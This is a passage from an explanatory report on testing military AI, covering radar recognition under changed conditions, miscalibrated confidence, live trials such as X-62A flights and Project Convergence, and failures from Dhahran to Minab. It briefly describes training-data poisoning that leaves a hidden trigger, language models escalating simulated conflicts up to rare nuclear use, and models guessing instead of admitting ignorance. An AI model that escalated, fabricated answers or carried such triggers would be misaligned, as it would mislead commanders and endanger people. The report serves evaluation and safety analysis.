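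Shaya trained a separate network on the blanked images, so the result shows only that a network could rely on the ground, not that an ordinary one does. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides a newer set of images that gives better evidence. It contains radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of surroundings. Shaya trained a network on the two simplest, sandstone and bare soil. It scored 96.8% on other images from those surroundings but 22.8% among factories, city streets and trees. When Shaya blanked out the background in both training and testing, the second score rose to 30.8%, so the background had caused some of the errors.

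Even with the background removed, the network was wrong more than two-thirds of the time. Liu and colleagues point out that buildings and trees can hide part of a vehicle or add their own echoes, which changes how the vehicle itself appears on radar.

Shaya also measured the effect of the radar's angle, giving every network 230 images of each vehicle type. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39% when it was 30 degrees away, and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. When tested at 45 degrees, a network trained only on images from 30 degrees scored 71.0%, while one that received half its images from 15 degrees scored 63.9%, because it had fewer images from the more useful angle. Using many more images might change this result, but Shaya did not test that.

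Thermal cameras have similar problems. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) tested drone detectors on sets of recordings they were not trained on. It scored them by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more targets with fewer false alarms. The mean score was 0.705 on the easiest unfamiliar set and 0.027 on the hardest. Some detectors lost a drone when the camera automatically adjusted its contrast. Flaws in the recordings and labels, which also hurt performance on familiar data, account for some of the low scores.

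### Distribution shift and misleading averages

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those in which it is used. Training adjusts a model to reduce its average error on the training images, so the model can come to rely on any cue that separates the labels, whether it is the shape of a turret or the grass around it. If all the tanks in the training set stood on grass and all the tractors on ploughed soil, the model could learn to tell them apart by the ground and then mistake a tank on a ploughed field for a tractor.

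A shift can also happen slowly. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) lists changing landscapes, dirt on a sensor and updates to the sensor's software among the causes. It calls detecting these shifts a major challenge.

A model's overall accuracy is an average over conditions, so it changes with how common each one is, as in the drone's winter campaign. It can even rise while one group gets worse. Shaya showed this by imitating an army that has radar images of most vehicles from every angle but lacks some. At first, all 40 vehicle types had training images from 15 degrees only, and the network scored 22.4% at 60 degrees. Shaya then replaced half the images of 30 types with images from 60 degrees. Accuracy on those types was now 68.6%, but accuracy on the other ten fell to 9.0%. Averaged over all 40 types, that is

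0.75 × 68.6 + 0.25 × 9.0 = 53.7%.

The overall score had more than doubled, but the network was less than half as likely as before to recognise the ten neglected types. It assigned 89.5% of their images to one of the 30 better-documented types. Shaya suggests that it had learned to treat the look of a 60-degree image as a sign that the vehicle was one of the 30. An army could make the same mistake by adding winter pictures of enemy tanks to a drone's training data but none of local tractors. The drone might then become more likely to mistake a tractor in the snow for a tank.

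### Why a wrong answer can come with high confidence

Most recognition models calculate a score for each label and turn the scores into percentages that add up to 100. The usual formula, called softmax, gives label i a confidence of

e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₖ)),

where zᵢ is the label's score. Suppose the drone's model has three labels and gives a picture a score of 5 for tank, 2 for shed and 1 for tractor. Its confidence in "tank" is 148.4 / 158.5, or 94%.

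Now suppose the drone sees a burnt-out bus, which fits none of the labels, and the scores are −5, −8 and −9. The differences between the scores are the same as before, so the model again assigns 94% confidence to "tank". The percentage only compares the labels with one another, so it does not measure whether the picture resembles anything in the training data. The National Academies committee wrote that AI models cannot robustly detect unfamiliar data.

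A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it should be right in 90% of the cases where it is 90% confident. To measure calibration error, testers group a model's answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the size of its group. If the Air Force program was 90% confident in every answer and right 25% of the time, its calibration error was 65 percentage points.

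Such an error would get past a common safeguard. Suppose commanders have an analyst check only the answers in which the program has less than 80% confidence, and accept the rest automatically. If the program had 90% confidence in every answer, the analyst would check none of them, and 75 in every 100 would be wrong. Shaya warns that vehicles missing from a radar library would also produce confident mistakes, although the experiment recorded only the label the network chose, not its confidence.

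Engineers can correct a model's confidence after training. A simple method divides all the scores by a number greater than one, which brings the percentages closer together without changing which label comes first. Engineers usually choose that number using labelled examples, but they may have none from the new conditions. More elaborate methods aim to work without them. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports a severe test in which models trained on photographs had to label sketches. Calibration errors exceeded 55% before correction, and the paper's method often brought them below 15%.

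A correction like this would make an analyst's job easier, but the model would not recognise any more tanks. Good calibration can also hide a failing group in the same way that good accuracy can. Suppose the drone is always 90% confident. It is right 99% of the time in clear weather, which makes up nine-tenths of its encounters, and 9% of the time in snow. Its overall accuracy is

0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 9 = 90%,

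so it appears perfectly calibrated, even though it is wrong about nearly everything it sees in snow.

### Deliberate deception

The National Academies report describes two broad ways an enemy can deliberately cause a distribution shift. The enemy can change what the sensor records, through camouflage, concealment or other physical deception, or corrupt the model's training data. After some attacks on training data, the model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, and the committee concluded that testers cannot try every possible trigger.

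The committee therefore recommended protecting the data and monitoring for drops in performance during use. Testers can simulate an attack to check that the monitors detect it. According to the report, ordinary weaknesses in software and networks may be a larger risk than attacks designed specifically for AI.

In 2019, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-term military research, announced a programme on the problem called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). DARPA said existing defences protected against specific attacks known in advance but remained vulnerable to others. The repaired Go programs in the previous section had the same weakness. GARD aimed to find defences that work against broad classes of attack, develop a theory of why models are vulnerable, and build realistic tests for those defences. Its researchers released a shared test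 platform, a software library and a set of benchmark images so that different teams could evaluate defences in the same way.

In 2025, DARPA began a second programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), to move such testing out of the laboratory. It aims to set up a team that attacks AI-enabled ground vehicles and aircraft under operational conditions. In the field, a moving vehicle with several sensors may resist a deception that works on a stored image, but it may also have weaknesses that laboratory attacks did not reveal. DARPA's public description of SABER does not include failure rates.

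### Inconsistent advice from language models

When military staffs use language models for planning, rewording a question can change the advice they get. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, gave five models a simulated military crisis and asked for free-form recommendations on how to respond. They used a program that compares the meaning of texts to measure how much the answers to the same question differed.

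All five models gave answers that differed in substance, and some recommended courses of action with little or nothing in common. Part of this variation came from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. When the researchers set temperature to zero and reworded the question without changing its meaning, most models' answers could vary even more than they had from randomness. Turning off the randomness therefore does not ensure consistent answers, because two officers will rarely phrase a question identically.

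Rare answers may matter more than how much answers typically vary. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) let five models control simulated countries. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. If a planning model makes a disastrous recommendation once in 50 runs on average, a tester who asks once has a 98% chance of missing it. The tester would need 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and those runs would cover only one wording of one crisis.

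Developers have since replaced all the models tested in both experiments, so the results don't describe current models, but the test method is still useful. Consistency is different from correctness, because a model may give two different plans that are both sound, or give the same bad advice every time. But if a model's advice depends on phrasing, a test with one phrasing is weak evidence of how the model will respond to another.

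### Guessing when the answer is unknown

Language models can also be confidently wrong about facts. War on the Rocks cites results from HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. When asked about things that do not exist, they made up answers up to 94% of the time. A staff officer could prompt a made-up answer by misspelling an enemy unit's name.

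Newer tests show large differences between models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses instead of admitting that it does not know:

guessing rate = wrong answers / questions not answered correctly.

In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), it reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gave these rates for three others:

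| Model | Developer | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

The comparison is inexact because the OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at their maximum effort setting, while Gemini 4 Carbon ran at a high setting. Still, the difference between 59% and 4% is large enough to matter when choosing a model for intelligence work.

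How often a model is wrong overall depends on how much it knows as well as on this rate. Suppose one model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses wrong on 59% of the other 100, giving 59 wrong answers. A second model answers 400 correctly and guesses wrong on 11% of the other 600, giving 66 wrong answers. On familiar subjects, the two are about equally likely to mislead an officer.

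If the officer asks both models 1,000 questions about a new enemy formation that neither has any information about, and their guessing rates stay the same, the first model gives 590 wrong answers and the second gives 110. The guessing rate therefore matters most outside the conditions a model knows well. The Artificial Analysis test covers factual knowledge, so an army would need to measure the rate again with its own documents and questions.

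### Whether newer models generalise better

Many of the failures above involve old models, and a reasonable reply is that newer ones cope better with unfamiliar conditions. Liu and colleagues' results support this in part. They trained ten recognition models on some radar images and tested them on others. Four of the models, with their accuracy in per cent, show the pattern:

| Difference between training and test | VGG16 (2014) | ConvNeXt (2022) | SARATR-X (2025) | HDANet |
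|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8 | 96.0 | 96.4 | 89.1 |
| New radar frequency band | 78.8 | 88.4 | 89.2 | 79.5 |
| Steeper viewing angle | 33.2 | 43.1 | 39.9 | 32.9 |
| Different side of the vehicle | 15.7 | 21.1 | 26.4 | 16.4 |
| New surroundings | 21.6 | 16.5 | 19.5 | 33.6 |
| New surroundings, woodland only | 6.8 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 27.6 |

ConvNeXt and SARATR-X beat the much older VGG16 when the frequency band or the angle changed, so part of their advantage carried over to unfamiliar conditions. But both did worse than VGG16 in new surroundings. HDANet, which also learns to separate the vehicle from its background, did best of the ten models in new surroundings, although SARATR-X beat it by seven points in the ordinary test. A buyer who chose between these two by their ordinary test scores would get SARATR-X, which recognised 2.7% of vehicles in woodland, instead of HDANet, which recognised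 27.6%. The buyer would not see this gap in the average for new surroundings either, because woodland made up only about 5% of the test images.

Shaya found that SARATR-X and ConvNeXt both scored 99.1% on MSTAR. With the vehicles blanked out, SARATR-X scored 79.2% and ConvNeXt 73.3%. SARATR-X, the newer model, was therefore better at using the background to classify the images, even though learning from about 180,000 radar images before its final training might have been expected to teach it what vehicles look like.

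Models' confidence estimates have improved more clearly. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) compared older and newer models on ordinary photographs, then on harder or altered ones. The older models became much more overconfident as the photographs changed, while the newer ones became only slightly so. Some newer models were better calibrated on unfamiliar pictures than on familiar ones. This can happen when a model is underconfident on familiar pictures, because its accuracy can then drop closer to its confidence on unfamiliar ones.

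A model's average performance may improve without any improvement in rare conditions. Suppose the drone's old model fails in 4% of ordinary encounters and in 80% of encounters with half-hidden tanks in snow, which make up 1% of the total. A new model fails in 1% of ordinary encounters but still fails in 80% of the snowy ones. The overall failure rate falls from 4.8% to 1.8%, but the snowy encounters now account for 45% of all failures instead of 17%, and troops who depend on the drone in those conditions are no safer than before.

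The overall score would also barely change if the next model did better in snow. Halving the failure rate in snow from 80% to 40% would lower the overall failure rate by 0.4 percentage points, about as much as the score on a 1,000-image test varies by chance. To learn whether a newer model handles a rare condition, testers need to collect enough examples of that condition and score them separately.

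Examples of unfamiliar conditions are scarce. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which looks for systematic errors in vehicle recognition, uses recordings of military and civilian vehicles made at a site in France and in snow near Kongsberg, Norway. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) tests recognition under three types of camouflage, but found only 69 images of vehicles under the type that hides them from several kinds of sensor. Even if a model recognised all 69, its failure rate against that camouflage could be as high as 4%.

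## Live trials and exercises

A live trial tests a real system with real sensors, weather, users and radio conditions, including some conditions that nobody chose to vary. Dust on a lens, a tired operator and a weak signal can occur together even if no tester thought of that combination. Live trials allow fewer repetitions and less control than a simulator or laboratory, so they are better at revealing problems than at measuring how often they occur.

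Paul Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds* describes a small DARPA trial of a system for detecting people. Engineers spent six days training it on Marines who walked around in front of it. On the seventh day, they challenged eight Marines to approach from about 300 metres away and touch it without being detected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted the whole way, two hid under a cardboard box, and one was disguised as a fir tree.

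The system had learned to recognize people walking, so it missed Marines giggling inside a cardboard box, whom any human guard would have noticed. The Marines had no copy of the model and no program to search for its weaknesses. They only had to behave in ways that the engineers had not included in the training.

Eight attempts are far too few to show that a system is highly reliable, but they can be enough to show that it isn't. If the system could detect 90% of Marines who were trying to fool it, the chance of missing all eight would be one in 100 million. The attempts were not fully independent, since two Marines shared a box, but even with only four independent attempts, the chance of missing them all would be one in 10,000. As with the repaired Go programs, training the system on somersaults might not protect it against other tricks.

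### AI pilots in real fighter aircraft

DARPA and the US Air Force have taken a more gradual approach with AI agents that fly fighter aircraft. In simulation, an agent comfortably beat a human pilot. The agents then moved to the X-62A, an F-16 heavily modified for testing. DARPA reported in 2024 that the aircraft made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and that engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over that period. Safety pilots sat in the cockpit, ready to switch off the agent and land the aircraft.

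Changing the software between flights let the engineers act quickly on what they learned, but it meant the 21 flights did not all test the same system. Even 21 flawless flights by an unchanged agent would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 13%.

The flights revealed a problem that the simulations had not. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* quotes Josh Wallin, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, as saying that many of the novel behaviours that had excited developers in simulation made the test pilots shut off the AI and end the test. A pilot in the aircraft has to decide within seconds whether a strange manoeuvre is clever or dangerous, a judgement that is not needed when a simulator scores the agent on whether it wins.

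Safety pilots make live flights acceptable, but when they take over from the agent, testers lose some of the outcomes they need to estimate reliability. The pilot may have prevented a crash or interrupted a sound manoeuvre, and testers can't observe which. Counting every takeover as a failure may overstate the failure rate, while counting only crashes will understate it. Testers can recreate the moment of takeover in a simulator and let the agent continue, but the result then depends on the simulator.

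The X-62A agents had an easier task than a combat pilot. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who managed the DARPA programme, told Aerospace America that the agents had "perfect" information and engaged with simulations instead of live sensors. The flights therefore tested whether an agent could handle a real aircraft in a dogfight, but not whether it could locate an enemy from imperfect sensor data.

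The AI agents lose that advantage in the next set of aircraft, where they have to use the same sensors as human pilots and make decisions with the same gaps in their knowledge. Under a programme called VENOM, engineers have fitted a few standard F-16s with a kit that lets an AI agent fly them. The kit leaves the jet's core software unchanged and, according to DARPA (2026), lets the pilot change between human and AI control by flipping a switch.

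The U.S. Air Force's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* describes months of ground tests, followed by flights with human pilots in June 2026 to confirm that the modified jets were safe. An AI agent first took control in July. The test pilot took off, handed control to the agent in the air, and took it back to land.

Valpiani's plan starts with dogfights and moves on to one-against-one encounters at increasing distances, until a human pilot could no longer see the opponent. Two-against-two and four-against-four encounters follow. If an agent does well at one stage and badly at the next, engineers have fairly few changes to investigate.

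In the later steps, the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of aircraft. A duel involves one pair of aircraft, a two-against-two encounter involves six pairs, and a four-against-four encounter involves 28. The aircraft in any pair could collide or misread each other's intentions. According to Valpiani, a new human pilot needs perhaps one to two years to become proficient in four-against-four encounters. The agents will also face electronic warfare at some point, but their weapons and the missiles they face will be simulated. DARPA has invested more than $132 million in the programme that includes these flights, which helps explain why testers cannot repeat each encounter thousands of times.

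### Ninety technologies in the desert

The US Army's Project Convergence exercise, held over ten days in July 2026 at Fort Irwin in California's Mojave Desert, tested far more at once. DVIDS's *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation* reported about 10,000 participants and more than 90 technologies. The exercise focused mainly on Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a network of largely commercial hardware and software that collects battlefield data and uses AI to help commanders make decisions.

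The 4th Infantry Division fought a resident unit that plays the enemy and chooses its own tactics. The Army kept equipment suppliers out of the training area, so soldiers had to deal with breakdowns themselves, as they might have to in war.

As temperatures approached 43°C, servers overheated and batteries ran down and would not charge, according to iFeng's *奔向AI战争的美军，掉线了？* (2026), a Chinese account of Wall Street Journal reporting. Sergeant Ramontez Bennett, who flew Anduril's Bolt-M, a small armed drone, said that strong sun forced it to land, a gust could send it into a hillside, and it lost its signal behind ridges. In DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026), Bennett added that the drone overheated if it stayed in the air too long.

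Some Starlink satellite internet terminals also overheated and carried less data, so soldiers cooled them with T-shirts soaked in ice water. Brigadier General Shane Taylor told Breaking Defense, in *Wet tees on Starlink* (2026), that the Army should look for such remedies before it spends four times as much on special equipment. That seems sensible for a terminal next to a vehicle carrying ice, but soldiers cannot cool a drone this way while it is flying.

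The heat was a known risk before the exercise. Shortly beforehand, the exercise's director, Lieutenant General Michael McCurry, told Breaking Defense (2026) that it had been 106°F (41°C) two days earlier and that the heat would affect all the electronics. Anduril had already tested the Bolt-M in hot and cold conditions. A drone can pass a heat test and still overheat in use if the failure depends on a combination of conditions, such as hot air, direct sun and a long hover.

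Other results depended on how the Army ran the exercise. Anduril says the Bolt-M has a range of more than 12 miles, but Bennett had flown it less than half that far, partly because the drones shared airspace with the division's other aircraft. Soldiers therefore had only short periods to fly and chose to make more flights over shorter distances. These flights are weak evidence about the drone's maximum range. A swarm of five small drones had to turn back when three helicopters carrying senior Army officials entered the same airspace, so that flight provided little evidence about the swarm.

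The enemy unit's jammers disrupted the drones' video until operators flew them higher. This worked at Fort Irwin, but on a battlefield a higher drone may be easier to see and shoot down.

Several things worked well. One platoon leader, with only one armoured vehicle left in the mock battle, used a drone to destroy passing enemy vehicles without exposing the platoon. A water-cooled drone flew by day and night. Major General Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, told Axios that a shared picture of friendly and enemy positions had helped the division fire and move faster (*Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert*, 2026). A squadron commander said that new data-sharing tools had cut the time needed to plan and communicate a mission by two-thirds.

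Even an exercise of this size left out much of a real war. NGC2 operated in real heat and hills, but part of its data traffic was artificial. *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (Borgeson, 2026) describes a team of more than 100 people who simulated neighbouring divisions and additional enemy forces, and generated messages to load the network. The Army could not provide all of this live because of cost, availability and the design of the experiment. The team was still working on more realistic simulations of jammed and unreliable networks.

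Army leaders declared the exercise a success on the day it ended and said core parts of NGC2 would soon go to more units. In DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026), General Christopher LaNeve, the acting chief of staff, called failures in the desert "good" because the Army could drop whatever did not work as advertised. Nearly two weeks later, the Army's test command was still working on its results. The Army may have had good reasons to expand parts of the system early, but it did not wait for the full evaluation.

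### When failed tests are a good sign

Anduril had already had several widely reported test failures in 2025. In May, the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats running the company's Lattice software. According to Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a blog post based on newspaper reporting, the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. They became a potential hazard to other vessels, and crews were still towing them ashore at nine the next morning. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but wrote in its follow-up report that company representatives had misguided the military.

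The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) reported that an August test of Anduril's Anvil system, which rams hostile drones, started a fire that burned 22 acres in Oregon. Two of Anduril's Altius drones crashed in Air Force tests, one after diving 8,000 feet, according to OODA Loop's *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. Anduril's Ghost X drone failed during an Army exercise in Germany in January. DroneXL (2025) reports that Anduril blamed a rotor and said it had fixed the problem, while an Army officer said the drone still needed better power management in extreme cold.

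An Anduril spokesperson told Reuters that the incidents the news agency had documented were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests, and that the company pushes its systems to the limit to learn and improve.

A test programme without failures may have been too easy, and buyers who punish every crash give companies a reason to avoid hard tests. But failures are acceptable as a way to learn only if testers expect that the system may fail and keep people and property out of the way. Engineers also need to find the cause and fix it, and somebody else needs to test the repair. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) warns against gutting the Pentagon's capacity for independent testing.

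By this standard, the Altius crashes are the easiest to defend, since it is much better to discover a dive in a test flight than on a combat mission. The drone boats are harder to defend because they endangered other vessels and, if the Navy's report was right, the company had given the military a misleading idea of how to use them or what they could do. The Oregon fire is also harder to defend because it caused damage that a well-contained test should prevent.

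Calling the failures "isolated examples" implies a low failure rate, which tests that push systems to their limits cannot show. If the tests were representative, four failures in 300 would suggest a rate of about 1.3%, with an upper limit of about 3%. But that figure would combine drones, boats and interceptors, and one of them could be failing far more often than the others.

Anduril's response to the Bolt-M's overheating is easier to check. The company says it is speeding up changes to the drone's cooling, software and operating procedures. Soldiers could fly the new version in the same desert next July, for as long as a real mission requires, and see whether it still overheats.

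### Separating hardware failures from AI failures

Most of the reported failures at Fort Irwin provide little evidence about AI. According to iFeng, soldiers flew the drones by hand with no AI assistance, but DefenseScoop reports that some drones could track targets automatically and that software let one operator fly three drones at once. Soldiers still identified the targets by watching the video.

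The table sorts the main incidents by what appears to have gone wrong:

| Incident | What failed | What it shows about the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bolt-M overheats | Cooling | Nothing about its decisions |
| Drones lose contact behind ridges | Radio link | Little, unless the drone was meant to carry on alone |
| Swarm turns back for helicopters | Airspace planning | Almost nothing |
| Ghost X fails in Germany | Rotor, according to Anduril | Nothing about its decisions |
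| Drone boats idle at sea | Autonomy software or its inputs | Something, but ordinary code may be to blame |
| Test pilots switch off the X-62A's agent | The agent's behaviour or the pilots' trust in it | A lot, but each case is ambiguous |
| Marines reach the detector unseen | Learned recognition | A lot |

Overheating and recognition failures both mean a failed mission for the soldiers who needed the drone, but they require different remedies. Engineers can put an overheating drone in a hot chamber, reproduce the failure and measure whether a new fan prevents it. Recognition failures are harder to reproduce, and harder to fix without creating new ones.

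Hardware failures also reduce how much testers learn about the AI. Suppose an army plans 40 flights to test whether a drone recognises tanks, but heat grounds it on 25. If it recognises the tank on all 15 remaining flights, the upper limit on its failure rate is 18% at 95% confidence, instead of the 7% that 40 successes would have supported. The missing flights would also be the ones at the hottest times of day, when warm ground can make a vehicle harder to see with a thermal camera, so the drone's recognition record would come mostly from easier conditions.

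Even the cause of a simple delay can be disputed. One drone from Theiss UAV Solutions took ten minutes to get into the air. The company's founder said three minutes was normal and suggested that an old battery, lack of training or another company's radio could have caused the delay. A soldier reported a 30-second lag with a drone from Teledyne, whose spokesperson called that "suspect" and said the company had had very little time to train the operators. Suppliers could not enter the training area, so they could not check at once whether the operator or the equipment was at fault. Kommersant's *Маневры Армии США с применением дронов и ИИ пошли не по сценарию* (2026) mentions that digital maps were sometimes unavailable. The fault could have been in the software, the servers or the connection.

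Evaluators can answer some of these questions by using logs. When soldiers reported a faulty application, the Army's evaluators compared their account with the system's digital records. Such a comparison may have been harder for the drones. Anduril said the Bolt-M was connected to NGC2, but the soldiers DefenseScoop interviewed said either that their drones were not connected or that they did not know whether they were.

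The evidence on software was more encouraging. Interia's *Wojna przyszłości miała wyglądać inaczej. Test armii USA ujawnił problemy*, citing Defense News, reports significant progress in running operations through NGC2 despite the many hardware problems. This is evidence that the network helped people command a division, which is a different task from recognising or choosing a target.

### One successful strike

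Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that during a demonstration in Sweden, a drone's AI system selected a target and the drone hit it, with the help of a map that people had drawn.

The strike showed that the drone could do this at least once, but one success in one attempt is consistent with a failure rate of up to 95%. Organisers can also make a system look more reliable than it is by choosing which attempt to publicise. For example, a drone that fails half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

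The map makes the result harder to interpret, because people had already narrowed down the possible targets. If a map confines a drone to an area where the only vehicle is the intended target, a drone that attacks every vehicle it sees will do just as well as one that can tell a tank from a tractor. A successful strike then gives no reason to believe that the drone can tell them apart.

A better demonstration would include things that the drone should not hit. Suppose the organisers put one tank among nine tractors. A drone that attacks vehicles at random would hit the tank one time in ten, while one that always recognises tanks would hit it every time, so a correct strike multiplies the odds that the drone recognises tanks, rather than attacking at random, by ten. A second correct strike, with the vehicles rearranged, brings the factor to 100. The organisers should also run some trials with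 only tractors, where the correct result is no strike.

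## Accidents and combat: failures in the field

Nobody chooses the conditions of a war the way organisers choose those of a demonstration, so a failure in combat can reveal conditions that testers left out. Investigators can sometimes work back from the damage to the cause. Three cases involving US forces, from 1991, 2003 and 2026, have left enough public evidence to ask which condition the tests missed, whether a search could have found it, and what else had to go wrong. Conventional software caused the 1991 failure and contributed to those in 2003. How much AI contributed in 2026 is still disputed.

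### A clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air-defence battery guarding the nearby air base did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to a rounding error in the battery's computer.

When the Patriot's radar detects an object that moves like a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be a moment later and searches only a small region of sky around that point, called the range gate. If the object appears there, the computer treats it as a Scud and tracks it. If the range gate is in the wrong place, the computer misses the missile.

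The prediction depends on accurate timing. The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, which the computer had to convert into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has no exact form in decimals, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. Each tick therefore came out about 0.0000000954 seconds too short. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, so the total error was

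3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds.

GAO gives 0.3433 seconds and shows how the error grew:

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances imply a target moving at about 2,000 metres a second. The same report gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles an hour, which would make the shift after 100 hours about 575 metres. Either shift is more than four times the 137 metres at which the computer would lose its target.

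The error was harmless in the conditions engineers had designed the Patriot for. They expected it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to twice the speed of sound, and to move every few hours to avoid detection. After four hours, the range gate for such an aircraft would have been about nine metres off. In Saudi Arabia, batteries stayed in one place to protect fixed sites, and their targets flew at five times the speed of sound.

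A search that varied running time could have found the fault with only a few simulated Scuds at longer and longer running times, because the shift grows steadily. A covering array for pairs of factors would also have worked if it included a running time well beyond 20 hours. Testing each factor alone might not have been enough, because a Scud just after start-up and a slow aircraft after eight hours would both have stayed inside the range gate. Running every line of code would not have helped either, because the same lines worked correctly all morning before failing the next day. The Army ran an endurance test after the war.

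On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army's Patriot office received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours of operation. The computer loses a Scud when the shift reaches 50%, which a straight-line projection puts at 20 hours. Army officials did not make this calculation because they assumed that no other users ran their batteries for eight hours or more at a time.

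They released a software fix on 16 February. Five days later they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds, but the crew at Dhahran had no instructions to do it every few hours. The new software arrived on 26 February, the day after the attack.

Israel had the data because its commanders had connected recorders to their Patriots. American commanders had decided not to, for fear that a recorder might shut the system down unexpectedly.

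### Patriot batteries and friendly aircraft in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side. The first was a British Tornado with a crew of two, returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The second was a US Navy F/A-18C, hit on 2 April. The Register (2004) reports that its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died instantly.

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that the Patriot had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the other as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, the pilot of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy system.

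The Patriot did its main job well. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success. A test that counted only missiles would have given it an almost perfect score, even though it was unsafe for friendly pilots.

The nine missiles arrived during a 30-day period in which friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The task force estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even a very rare error was therefore likely to occur.

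Suppose the batteries made two million such observations, and their software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile once in 100,000. The software would then report 20 false missiles and nine real ones. Engineers had designed the Patriot's largely automatic mode for heavy missile attacks. With perhaps 900 real missiles, the same 20 mistakes would be only about 2% of the missiles reported. Trusting the software would be sensible in that kind of war, but dangerous when so few of the reported missiles were real.

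Other safeguards should have caught the 20 mistakes. A friendly aircraft carries equipment that identifies it by answering a coded radio signal. The version in use, Mode IV, performed very poorly. The task force noted that it had also done so in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Batteries also had poor links to other radars, and sometimes to their own headquarters, so a crew often had little else to check the display against.

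The Patriot crew was the last safeguard, but the Army had trained operators to trust the software. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army said in a briefing that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened operators' ability to track aircraft. British investigators blamed a failure of the Tornado's identification system, and described the Patriot crew as inexperienced, heavily reliant on technology, and without equipment that could have helped it recognise the aircraft.

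Overreliance means accepting a system's output without checking it against other evidence. An operator who does this adds no protection because they repeat the system's mistakes. In the example, if the identification equipment clears 18 of the 20 misclassified aircraft, a crew that always follows the software would be expected to shoot down the other two. A crew that catches nine in ten of the remaining mistakes would reduce that expected number to 0.2.

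Testers could have searched for the classification errors. In a simulator, a program could vary the speed, height and approach of a friendly aircraft with its identification equipment switched off, and look for flight paths that the software labels as missiles. Representative tests would have been much less practical. If two million observations led to two wrongful shots, the rate was one in a million, and showing that a system does better takes about three million trials without a wrongful shot. Exercises had already revealed the failures of Mode IV, so testers did not need a new search to find them.

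The task force recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to software, displays and training. It also recommended safe return corridors for aircraft. More human control is a drawback in a heavy missile attack, when an operator may have only seconds to decide. The task force expected future wars to involve aircraft and missiles at the same time, so testers would need to try the same settings and crews with both.

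### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults dead. The US government has not formally accepted responsibility, but *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen) reports that the military's first assessments, finished within a week, indicated that the United States had hit the school.

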